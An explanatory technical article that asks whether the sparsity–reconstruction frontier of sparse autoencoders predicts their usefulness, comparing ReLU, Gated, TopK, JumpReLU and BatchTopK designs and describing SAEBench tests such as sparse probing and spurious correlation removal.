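# Whether the sparsity–reconstruction frontier predicts how useful a sparse autoencoder is

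## What does the sparsity–reconstruction frontier measure?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model to break that activity into parts people can understand. It approximates each vector of activity as a sum of a few learned directions, chosen from a list of thousands or millions. Researchers have proposed many SAE designs since 2023, and most have argued for their design with a plot of how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activity against how many directions it uses. The best curve on that plot is the sparsity–reconstruction frontier. A design that does better on this plot is not necessarily more useful.

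### Activations, superposition and the autoencoder

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector, which later layers use. Single entries of the vector are hard to interpret. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that one neuron in a small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Most later work starts from the set-up in this Anthropic paper.

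The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (roughly, concepts) than it has dimensions. It gives each feature its own direction and lets the directions overlap, which does little harm when only a few features are present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks.

If that picture is right, an activation vector is roughly a sparse sum of feature directions, and one can try to find the directions by looking for a dictionary that makes such sums come out. An SAE is a cheap way of looking. In its original form it computes, for an activation vector $x$,

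$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds a bias and applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent, the learned unit of an SAE. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The number of latents is the SAE's width, and it usually far exceeds the number of dimensions in $x$. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports widths of up to 16 million for GPT-4.

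Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The squared distance measures how badly the reconstruction misses. The other term adds up the latent activations, so it falls when fewer latents are active, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction error the SAE will accept in exchange for sparsity. (Training also has to fix the length of the decoder directions. Otherwise the SAE could shrink every activation, lengthen every direction to compensate, and escape the penalty without becoming any sparser.)

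Ideally, the loss would penalise the number of active latents, but that number changes in whole steps and so provides no gradient to train on. The loss penalises the sum of activations instead, which can shrink activations without increasing sparsity. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a single latent whose correct activation is 1. If its actual activation is $z$ and $\lambda = 1$, the loss is $(1-z)^2 + z$, which is lowest at $z = 1/2$, so the penalty halves the activation but the latent stays active. Several later designs exist mainly to remove this shrinkage, some by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest latents on each token.

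The loss has no term for meaning or for the features the language model uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats the recovery of a specified structure as a separate endpoint from the one the loss optimises.

### Sparsity and fidelity as numbers

The horizontal axis of the plot is L0, the average number of latents active per token, $\mathbb{E}\|z\|_0$. A lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Unless its design fixes the number of active latents, an SAE with an L0 of 40 may use ten on one token and ninety on another.

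The vertical axis varies from paper to paper. The plainest choice is the mean squared error, $\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$, but its size depends on how large the activations happen to be in a given model and layer. Researchers therefore divide it by the error of a trivial guess, the average activation vector $\bar{x}$. That ratio is the fraction of variance unexplained, and explained variance is what remains:

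$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}.$$

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average every time.

Explained variance weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, and in some models one direction accounts for nearly all the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) traces this to a handful of abnormally large activation values. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a single direction carries about 99.9% of the variance. The paper's SAEs reconstructed that direction almost exactly but missed 33% of the variance in the rest of the space. They still had an explained variance of 99.96%, because the rest of the space holds only about 0.11% of the total variance, and a third of that is about 0.04%. Excluding the first token of each text, a common precaution,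 fixes the problem in Llama-3.1-8B but barely helps in Qwen.

A direction with high variance may also have little effect on what the model does. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Braun and colleagues in which the highest-variance direction at one site had no measurable function after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for that direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's outputs used two.

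Loss recovered goes at this second problem by asking whether the language model still works. It compares three runs of the model on the same text. One run is normal; in another the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation vector at the chosen layer; in the last, zeros replace it. Each run has a cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Writing these losses as $H_{\text{orig}}$, $H^*$ and $H_0$, the score is

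$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_0 - H^*}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}.$$

Suppose the original loss is 2.5, splicing in the reconstruction raises it to 2.7, and zeroing the activations raises it to 10. The score is $7.3/7.5$, or 0.973. A better SAE that brings the spliced loss down to 2.6 halves the increase in loss, but its score is only $7.4/7.5$, or 0.987. Zeroing the activations raises the loss so much that even a roughly working SAE scores close to 1, and real differences between SAEs look tiny.

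For example, Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss on this measure, but GPT-4 with the reconstruction spliced in predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Some researchers replace the activations with their average instead of zeros, which gives a baseline with lower loss. If this baseline's loss were 5 in the example above, the two SAEs would score 0.92 and 0.96. Shi and colleagues warn that scores computed against the two baselines are not comparable.

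The choice of baseline doesn't change how SAEs on one model and layer rank, because it rescales every score in the same way. It does matter for judging whether a gap between scores is large. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) avoids the issue by reporting the raw increase in loss.

### How to draw a frontier, and how to read one

One SAE gives one point on the plot. To get a curve, researchers hold the design and width fixed and train a series of SAEs at different sparsities, by varying $\lambda$ or, in designs that fix the number of active latents, $k$. They then do the same for a rival design on the same activations. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran the largest public comparison for their benchmark, *SAEBench*, which covers over 200 SAEs of seven designs. They trained the SAEs on the same data in the same order, aiming for L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and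 640 for every design and width.

One curve dominates another if it has better reconstruction at every L0. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example using SAEs with 131,072 latents on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. It compares TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents, with AEN, a new design that reweights the sparsity penalty for each latent.

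| Target L0 | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, AEN | Inactive latents, TopK | Inactive latents, AEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.505 | 0.199 | 88.0% | 55.4% |
| 64 | 0.580 | 0.400 | 80.2% | 45.0% |
| 128 | 0.656 | 0.469 | 80.3% | 39.3% |

TopK dominates at all three sparsities. Its advantage looks more striking when we compare how many active latents each method needs for similar reconstruction. TopK with 32 active latents explains more variance than AEN does with about 126. Papers often report this kind of comparison. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, for instance, summarised the advantage of their Gated design by saying that it needs half as many active latents for comparable fidelity. The frontier does not measure how much of the dictionary is used, so TopK dominates even though at least four fifths of its latents never fire, as the table's last two columns show.

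In SAEBench, the designs separate clearly below an L0 of about 100, but most of them bunch together between 100 and 500, so a claim that one design leads the frontier is definite only if it gives a range of L0. On some published curves, a denser SAE even reconstructs worse than a sparser one, which the Gated paper attributes to difficulties in training. A fair comparison also requires choosing what to hold equal, such as width or training compute. Training a Gated SAE takes up to 1.5 times the compute of an ordinary one of the same width, so the Gated paper compares Gated SAEs with ordinary ones that have 50% more latents.

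### Why the field adopted it

Nobody has a list of the features inside a language model, so an SAE can't be scored against known answers the way an image classifier is scored against labelled photographs. Bricken and colleagues reported spending quite some time looking for a single metric for SAEs, comparable to test loss elsewhere in machine learning, and finding nothing satisfactory. They tried measuring the total information needed to describe the dictionary and the data, but this did not track how interpretable the latents seemed, and an SAE with hundreds of latents active per token could score better than a much sparser one. They relied instead on a combination of reading the latents by hand, counting how often latents fire, reconstruction loss, and toy models with known features.

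Reconstruction at a given sparsity was attractive because it needs no labels or human judgement, anyone can compute it for any SAE, and it is very nearly the quantity that training already minimises. It also separates designs, which the alternatives often failed to do. When Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues asked five people to rate latents from three designs, the ratings were much the same for all three, while the frontier ranked them. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still opens its comparison by plotting loss recovered, measured against the zero baseline, over a range of sparsities.

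Besides being convenient, the frontier has a theoretical justification. If activations are sparse sums of feature directions, a dictionary containing those directions should reconstruct the activations well with few active latents. An SAE that reconstructs badly at every sparsity has presumably missed something. Karvonen and colleagues accordingly call a good frontier "necessary but not sufficient". A dictionary with other directions might also reconstruct well with few active latents, so a good frontier doesn't establish that an SAE has found the right ones.

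Gao and colleagues describe a limiting case, which SAEBench repeats, where an SAE scores perfectly on the frontier but explains nothing. An SAE of infinite width that may use only one latent per token can place a latent at every possible activation vector. Its error is then zero at an L0 of 1, which no other SAE can beat. But the dictionary is only a lookup table. Two sentences about the same subject would activate two unrelated latents, and nothing in the dictionary would record what the sentences have in common.

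The frontier also becomes trivial at the other extreme, when L0 approaches the number of dimensions in the activation vector, because the activations no longer need to be compressed. SAEBench includes principal component analysis (PCA), which rotates data onto its main axes, as a baseline. PCA reconstructs the activations perfectly, with about as many active components as the model has dimensions.

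The lookup table shows that good reconstruction does not mathematically guarantee usefulness. But nobody trains SAEs at either extreme, so experiments are needed to find out whether the two are linked at settings people actually use, such as a width of 65,000 and an L0 of 50.

### The question, stated precisely

Let $R(a, n, k)$ be the reconstruction score of an SAE with design $a$, width $n$ and L0 of $k$. Let $U(a, n, k)$ be its downstream score, which measures how well the latents work for a task such as detecting or deleting a named concept. The question "Does the frontier predict usefulness?" can mean any of three things.

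**Across designs.** For two designs $a$ and $b$ with the same width and L0, does $R(a, n, k) > R(b, n, k)$ imply $U(a, n, k) > U(b, n, k)$? A paper that presents a new design with a better frontier suggests that it does.

A comparison **across sparsities** keeps design and width fixed and varies L0. $R$ rises almost automatically with $k$, because more active latents leave less error. The frontier therefore doesn't show which sparsity is most useful. To determine that, we need to know whether $U$ also rises with $k$, peaks at some value, or falls.

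**Comparisons across widths** keep the design and L0 fixed while the dictionary grows. Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare reconstruction error this way, since a wider dictionary has a looser bottleneck. Picking one latent out of 4,096 conveys 12 bits, and picking one out of 65,536 conveys 16, so the wider SAE gets more information through the same number of active latents. We should therefore expect $R$ to improve somewhat even if the latents are no better, as in a mild version of the lookup table example.

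The answers can differ, and a single correlation over a mixed collection of SAEs would not separate them. Many downstream scores vary strongly with L0. If one design's SAEs were denser than another's, they could do better on both reconstruction and a downstream score even if the design itself contributed nothing. For this reason, Karvonen and colleagues recommend that anyone testing a new design train several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200, alongside directly comparable baselines.

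## How do the competing architectures work, and what did their authors test?

The five designs covered here use the same decoder. They differ in the rule that turns the encoder's raw outputs into activations, and in how training sets that rule. The raw output for latent $i$ is its pre-activation,

$$\pi_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i ,$$

where $w_i$ is the latent's encoder direction and $b_i$ its bias. The ReLU design dates from 2023 and the other four from 2024. All their papers report a frontier, but some test little else.

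A small example shows what each rule does. An SAE with five latents receives the activation vector $x = (2, 1, 0.2)$. Each latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding, and the five directions are $A = (1,0,0)$, $B = (0,1,0)$, $C = (0,0,1)$, $D = (0.6,-0.8,0)$ and $E = (-0.6,0.8,0)$. The vector is exactly $2A + B + 0.2C$. D has a pre-activation of 0.4 only because its direction overlaps with A's, so it is a false positive.

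| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Active latents | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-activations, biases at 0) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | | |
| ReLU, biases at 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 4 | 0.16 |
| ReLU, biases at −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.54 |
| Gated, gate biases at −0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.04 |
| TopK, $k = 2$ | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.04 |
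| JumpReLU, a threshold per latent | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| BatchTopK, $k = 2$, batch of two tokens | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.04 |

### ReLU with an L1 penalty

The original design sets $z_i = \max(0, \pi_i)$ and adds an L1 penalty, $\lambda \|z\|_1$, to the loss. With the biases at zero, ReLU removes only E. D stays active, which raises the number of active latents and makes the reconstruction worse.

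A ReLU encoder can silence D only by lowering its pre-activation, for instance through the bias. Biases of −0.5 silence both C and D, but they also take 0.5 off A and B, and the error more than triples. A and B shrink because the pre-activation determines both whether a latent fires and how strongly. The L1 penalty pushes training towards this shrinkage.

In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of the Gated paper, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues measured the resulting shrinkage in real SAEs. Their measure, $\gamma$, is the number that gives the lowest error when every reconstruction is divided by it. A $\gamma$ of 1 means no systematic shrinkage, and 0.8 means the reconstructions are a fifth too short. Shrinkage is worst in the sparsest SAEs, where the penalty is strongest. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a ReLU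 SAE with about 10 active latents had a $\gamma$ of 0.77, and one with 28 had 0.88.

### Gated: separating whether from how much

A Gated SAE computes two numbers for each latent. One determines whether it fires, and the other sets its strength:

$$z = \mathbb{1}[W_{\text{gate}}\,x + b_{\text{gate}} > 0] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{mag}}\,x + b_{\text{mag}}).$$

The bracket is 1 or 0 for each latent, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In the example, gate biases of −0.5 set C, D and E to zero but leave A and B at full strength. Each row of $W_{\text{mag}}$ is a rescaled copy of the corresponding row of $W_{\text{gate}}$, so the design adds only two parameters per latent.

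A gate that jumps from 0 to 1 gives no usable gradient, so the training works on the gate's pre-activations, $\pi_{\text{gate}} = W_{\text{gate}}\,x + b_{\text{gate}}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}})\|_1 + \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}}))\|_2^2 .$$

The L1 penalty now applies to the gate, not the strengths. Alone, the penalty would push the gates shut, so the last term requires the gate's own values to reconstruct $x$ as well. This reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the gate's values, which the penalty shrinks, don't distort the real decoder.

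The experiments used a one-layer model and two larger ones, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. In the larger models, SAEs were trained at three sites: the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output), the outputs of the attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and the outputs of the MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Gated SAEs had a better frontier than ReLU SAEs at every site in Pythia and nearly every site in Gemma. On the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a Gated SAE with 12 active latents recovered 97.14% of the loss, about the same as a ReLU SAE with 28 (97.15%). A Gated SAE with 28 active latents raised the model's loss by 0.25, compared with 0.49 for the ReLU SAE. The Gated SAEs also eliminated shrinkage, with $\gamma$ close to 1.

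Correcting shrinkage explains only a small part of this gain. When the researchers froze a ReLU SAE from the one-layer model and refitted only the strengths of its latents, most of the gap to Gated remained. They attribute the rest to better encoder and decoder directions, though another of their experiments suggests the encoder matters more. They replaced the encoders with a slower search algorithm, related to matching pursuit, that looks for a good sparse combination of each decoder's directions. The best ReLU dictionary then came very close to the best Gated one. A large gap on the frontier therefore need not mean that one dictionary contains much better directions than the other.

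The Gated paper also reports a blinded interpretability study. Five raters for Pythia and seven for Gemma, drawn from the researchers and their colleagues, made 342 judgements of whether a randomly chosen latent had an explanation, scoring 2 for yes, 1 for maybe and 0 for no. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average than ReLU latents, with an interval from 0 to 0.26, and a test for a Gated advantage fell just short of significance ($p = 0.06$). The advantage came almost entirely from MLP outputs, where it was 0.40. On the residual stream, where the frontier gain was large, ReLU latents scored slightly higher. The paper concludes that the two designs are similarly interpretable, and cautions that interpretability may be only weakly related to usefulness in tasks such as steering a model.

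### TopK: a fixed budget per token

TopK replaces the penalty with a limit:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}_k\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big),$$

where $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset, and the rule keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. The main loss is just the squared error. Nothing in it rewards small activations, and the researcher chooses L0 directly instead of searching for the $\lambda$ that produces it.

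Gao and colleagues tested whether TopK SAEs avoid shrinkage by keeping each SAE's choice of active latents and searching for the strengths that reconstructed best. These were higher on average than the encoder's strengths in ReLU SAEs, but not systematically higher or lower in TopK SAEs.

In wide SAEs, many latents also stop firing altogether, or die, during training. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in some of Gao and colleagues' runs. To reduce this, they initialized the encoder directions parallel to the decoder directions and added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents, typically the 512 with the highest pre-activations, to reconstruct the error left by the active latents. With these changes, only 7% of latents in the 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 were dead by the end of training.

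The fixed budget gives a token with little to represent as many latents as a complicated one, which Gao and colleagues call "likely suboptimal". The SAE also becomes tuned to its particular $k$, so letting many more latents through after training makes the reconstruction substantially worse.

The frontier comparisons used GPT-2 small and GPT-4. TopK had lower squared error than ReLU and roughly the same as Gated in GPT-2 small with 32,768 latents. With 131,072 latents, it increased the model's loss less than either.

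Gao and colleagues tested qualities other than sparsity and reconstruction more extensively than the other 2024 papers discussed here, because they regarded the frontier as a means to finding useful features. They ran three main tests on the latents of GPT-2 small.

Probe loss measures whether an SAE has a latent for a concept we would expect it to have. The researchers collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks on subjects such as sentiment and people's occupations. For each task, they fitted a one-variable classifier to every latent and kept the best. The classifier's input is the latent's pre-activation, so a latent can do well even if the TopK rule would have set it to zero.

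The test of explanations used Neuron to Graph, an automatic method that looks for short token patterns, with wildcards, that predict when a latent fires. A good explanation has high precision, meaning that the latent fires where the pattern occurs, and high recall, meaning that the pattern covers the places where the latent fires. The method takes little compute but can express only simple patterns, so a latent for an abstract idea may score badly even if a person could describe it in a sentence.

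To measure ablation sparsity, the researchers deleted one latent at a time and computed what fraction of the model's scores for all possible next tokens effectively changed, over a span of 16 positions. The fraction was 10–14% for latents, compared with 60% for single coordinates of the residual stream.

In the comparison between TopK and ReLU, the frontier predicted the other reported results. At a given L0, TopK generally had the better probe loss, and its explanations had over 1.5 times the recall of ReLU's and more than 0.9 times the precision. This is the best evidence in the original papers that a design with a better frontier also has more useful latents, though it covers only two designs, and the weaker one, ReLU, was the old baseline.

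Increasing $k$ improved reconstruction and probe loss and made the effects of deleting a latent sparser, but it made explanations worse. At $k = 512$, however, close to the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's activations, probe loss got worse and the effects of deleting a latent became less sparse. Many latents fired on a large share of tokens at that point, and the SAE may have been approaching a solution like PCA.

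In another experiment, the researchers tested explanations and reconstruction together by replacing each latent's activation with the value its token pattern predicted, decoding the result and running the model on it. SAEs with more latents and a smaller $k$ gave lower loss, although a smaller $k$ makes ordinary reconstruction worse. This 2024 result already showed that the best sparsity depends on the intended use.

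### JumpReLU: a learned threshold for each latent

JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary again. Each latent has its own threshold $\theta_i$, and its activation is

$$z_i = \pi_i \, H(\pi_i - \theta_i),$$

where $H$ is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged. In the example, suppose training has given C a threshold of 0.1, because its small activations are usually genuine, and the others a threshold of 0.6. C then survives at 0.2 while D's false alarm of 0.4 does not, and the reconstruction is perfect. (A Gated SAE with shared directions computes the same kind of function, so these two designs differ mainly in training.)

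The loss is the squared error plus $\lambda \|z\|_0$, a penalty proportional to the number of active latents. This penalty avoids shrinkage but provides no gradient for training the thresholds.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues get round this by considering the average loss over all the data, which does change smoothly. Raising $\theta_i$ slightly affects only the tokens whose pre-activations lie just above it. On each of these tokens, the SAE saves $\lambda$ by losing the latent but may reconstruct worse. The slope of the average loss is

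$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\big)\, p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}).$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, $I_i$ measures how much the latent contributes to reconstruction on those borderline tokens, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. Training estimates the slope from the tokens in each batch whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window around $\theta_i$. The threshold rises when borderline activations contribute less than $\lambda$ and falls when they contribute more. This technique is a straight-through estimator, which replaces a slope that is zero or undefined with an artificial one.

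The JumpReLU paper compares JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B, at three layers and the same three kinds of site as the Gated paper. JumpReLU raised the model's loss less than Gated did at any given L0. It did at least as well as TopK, and often slightly better. The researchers call JumpReLU a "mild improvement".

Part of that improvement may come from latents that fire very often, which tend to be harder to interpret. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs both had more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. These made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or at most 78 latents, but 70 of them would account for at least seven of the active latents on an average token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that removing them might move JumpReLU's frontier back towards Gated's.

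In the JumpReLU paper, human raters scored all three designs about the same, but they made only 405 judgements across 81 SAEs. With 135 judgements per design, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than about ten percentage points. The automated study was far larger, covering 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. A language model, Gemini Flash, wrote an explanation for each latent and then used it to predict the latent's activations on the same texts. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated, but this difference was much smaller than the variation among latents within each design. The comparison also pooled SAEs with very different sparsities, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the design. An untrained SAE with random weights scored markedly lower, so the method can at least distinguish a trained dictionary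 from a random one.

Neither study tested SAEs in a practical application. The paper acknowledges this and says it is unclear how well such ratings reflect SAEs' usefulness in practice.

### BatchTopK: a budget shared over a batch

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, kept TopK's direct control of sparsity but dropped the requirement that every token use the same number of latents. For a batch of $n$ tokens, the rule keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations anywhere in the batch:

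$$z_{ij} = \pi_{ij}\,\mathbb{1}[\pi_{ij} \ge \tau],$$

where $i$ now indexes the token and $j$ the latent, and $\tau$ is the $(n \times k)$-th largest value in the batch. Training uses squared error and the same auxiliary loss for dead latents as TopK.

Suppose the example also has a second token, with the activation vector $(1.5, 1.2, 1.1)$. With $k = 2$, the batch keeps its four largest activations, which are 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1. The new token keeps all three latents and is reconstructed perfectly, while the original token keeps only A. The original token's error rises from 0.04 to 1.04, but the total error over both tokens falls from 1.25 with TopK to 1.04. The original token loses B, which was really present with an activation of 1.0, because the other token's activations were larger.

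That dependence would be awkward when using the SAE on a single text, so the researchers replace the rule with a fixed threshold after training. They set the threshold to the smallest surviving activation in a batch, averaged over many batches. In use, a BatchTopK SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all its latents.

In the trained SAEs, some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. Many of the lowest counts came from the start-of-text token, which carries little information.

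Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with $k$ at 16, 32 and 64. It beat TopK on both models. On GPT-2 small, it also beat JumpReLU on both squared error and the increase in the model's loss. On Gemma, BatchTopK had the lower squared error at every sparsity, but JumpReLU increased the model's loss less at $k = 32$ and $k = 64$, so which design leads the frontier there depends on the measure used.

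Bussmann and colleagues argue that BatchTopK is more practical than JumpReLU because it hits a chosen L0 without trial runs, whereas JumpReLU requires a search over $\lambda$. An appendix to the JumpReLU paper already describes a penalty that steers training towards a target L0, which reduces this advantage. Bussmann and colleagues did not test interpretability, but they expected BatchTopK latents to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the designs are so similar.

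### Which designs are in use in 2026

Training SAEs for every layer of a large model is expensive, so many researchers use suites released by a few organisations. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang et al., 2026) lists the activation rules of five such suites, none of which uses plain ReLU or Gated. Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope use TopK, while Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and the paper's own suite for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models use JumpReLU.

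*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for all layers of seven Qwen models, at an L0 of 50 or 100. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its training penalizes latents that fire too often, which the original JumpReLU paper reported as a weakness. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it also uses Matryoshka training, in which nested portions of the dictionary must each reconstruct the activations without the rest.

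Older SAEs are also still in use. The 44 released SAEs that Delisle and Tan examined in November 2026 included the TopK SAEs OpenAI had published for GPT-2.

Researchers who train their own SAEs often use BatchTopK. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it throughout, with a fixed threshold after training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on Qwen3-8B. Matryoshka is a training objective that can be combined with an activation rule. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) used it with BatchTopK for their main experiments in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*.

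The frontier still influences which design people pick. He et al. say they chose JumpReLU because it had slightly outperformed Gated and TopK on the frontier in earlier work, and because Gemma Scope had performed well in practice.

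## How is the usefulness of a sparse autoencoder measured?

Researchers can score an SAE's usefulness with SAEBench, a benchmark of eight tests by Karvonen and colleagues. One test measures loss recovered, and the other seven produce downstream scores. Some tests use latents as inputs to a classifier, some delete or change them, and some examine them one at a time. SAEBench doesn't combine the results into a single number, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

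### Finding a concept with a few latents

If an SAE has a latent for French text, that latent alone should distinguish French from other languages. k-sparse probing checks this with labelled data. SAEBench has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, which cover professions in short biographies, product categories and sentiment in Amazon reviews, the language of a document, the programming language of GitHub code, and the topic of news articles. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, cut to 128 tokens. The test has four steps:

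1. Run every text through the language model and the SAE, and average each latent's activation over the text's tokens.
2. Rank the latents by how much their average activation differs between positive and negative examples, and keep the top $k$.
3. Train a logistic regression classifier on those $k$ numbers.
4. Report its accuracy on the test texts.

In symbols, with $T_1$ and $T_0$ as the positive and negative training examples and $z_{ji}$ as latent $i$'s activation on example $j$, step 2 keeps the latents with the largest values of

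$$\left| \frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j \in T_1} z_{ji} - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j \in T_0} z_{ji} \right| .$$

SAEBench runs the test with $k$ at 1, 2 and 5, and concentrates on $k = 1$. A high score at $k = 1$ requires one latent per concept. For comparison, a classifier that reads a single coordinate of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream at layer 12 is right about 65% of the time.

The frontier does not measure whether an SAE has one latent per concept. L0 counts how many latents fire on a token, so it stays the same if an SAE replaces its French latent with ten latents for French on different subjects, only one of which fires at a time. Reconstruction may even improve, but each latent now fires on only some of the French texts.

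SAEBench later gained a second version of the test, sae-probes. It uses 113 binary datasets that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* to compare SAE classifiers with ordinary ones. The tasks are more varied and often harder. They include predicting whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball and whether one sentence logically implies another.

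The method also differs in that the classifier uses only the last token's latents, not an average over the text. The strength of its L1 penalty is chosen by cross-validation, which trains on part of the data and checks on the rest. Kantamneni and colleagues scored classifiers by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, but the SAEBench version also reports accuracy. The software can also run with scarce training data or unbalanced classes, but its documentation, PyPI's *SAE Probes Benchmark*, recommends the normal setting for a standard comparison.

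A "sparse probing" score could come from either the original tasks or sae-probes, since PyPI's *SAE Bench* page lists both. The two versions are not interchangeable. Chanin (2026) ran both on a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* With one latent, accuracy was 0.722 on the original tasks and 0.763 on sae-probes. With five latents, accuracy was higher on the original tasks, at 0.852 compared with 0.800 on sae-probes.

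### Removing a spurious correlation

Suppose someone trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier can succeed by detecting profession, gender or both. Marks and colleagues proposed SHIFT, a repair in which a person inspects the latents that influence the classifier and deletes those unrelated to profession. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues automated this repair and turned it into a score, spurious correlation removal (SCR), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024).

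The biographies come from a dataset called Bias in Bios, which gives each person's occupation and gender. A biased training set contains only male professors and female nurses, while a balanced test set contains all four combinations. The researchers train a linear classifier on the biased set, using the language model's activations as input. They also train a separate classifier to detect gender, and use it to find the latents that carry gender information. Latent $i$ gets the attribution score

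$$I_i = (d_i \cdot p)\,(\bar{z}_i^{+} - \bar{z}_i^{-}),$$

where $d_i$ is its decoder direction, $p$ is the gender classifier's weight vector, and the bars are the latent's average activations on texts about the two genders. The first factor measures how strongly the latent pushes the gender classifier, and the second measures how much more it fires for one gender. A latent that fires equally for both scores zero, however hard it pushes.

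The test then sets the $N$ latents with the largest absolute scores to zero and applies the biased classifier, without retraining, to the balanced set. The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the deletion achieves:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}} .$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on profession before the deletion, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If $A_{\text{base}}$ is 0.60, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is 0.72 and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is 0.95, the score is $0.12/0.35$, or 0.34, which means the deletion closed about a third of the gap between $A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{oracle}}$. If accuracy had instead fallen to 0.55, the score would be −0.14.

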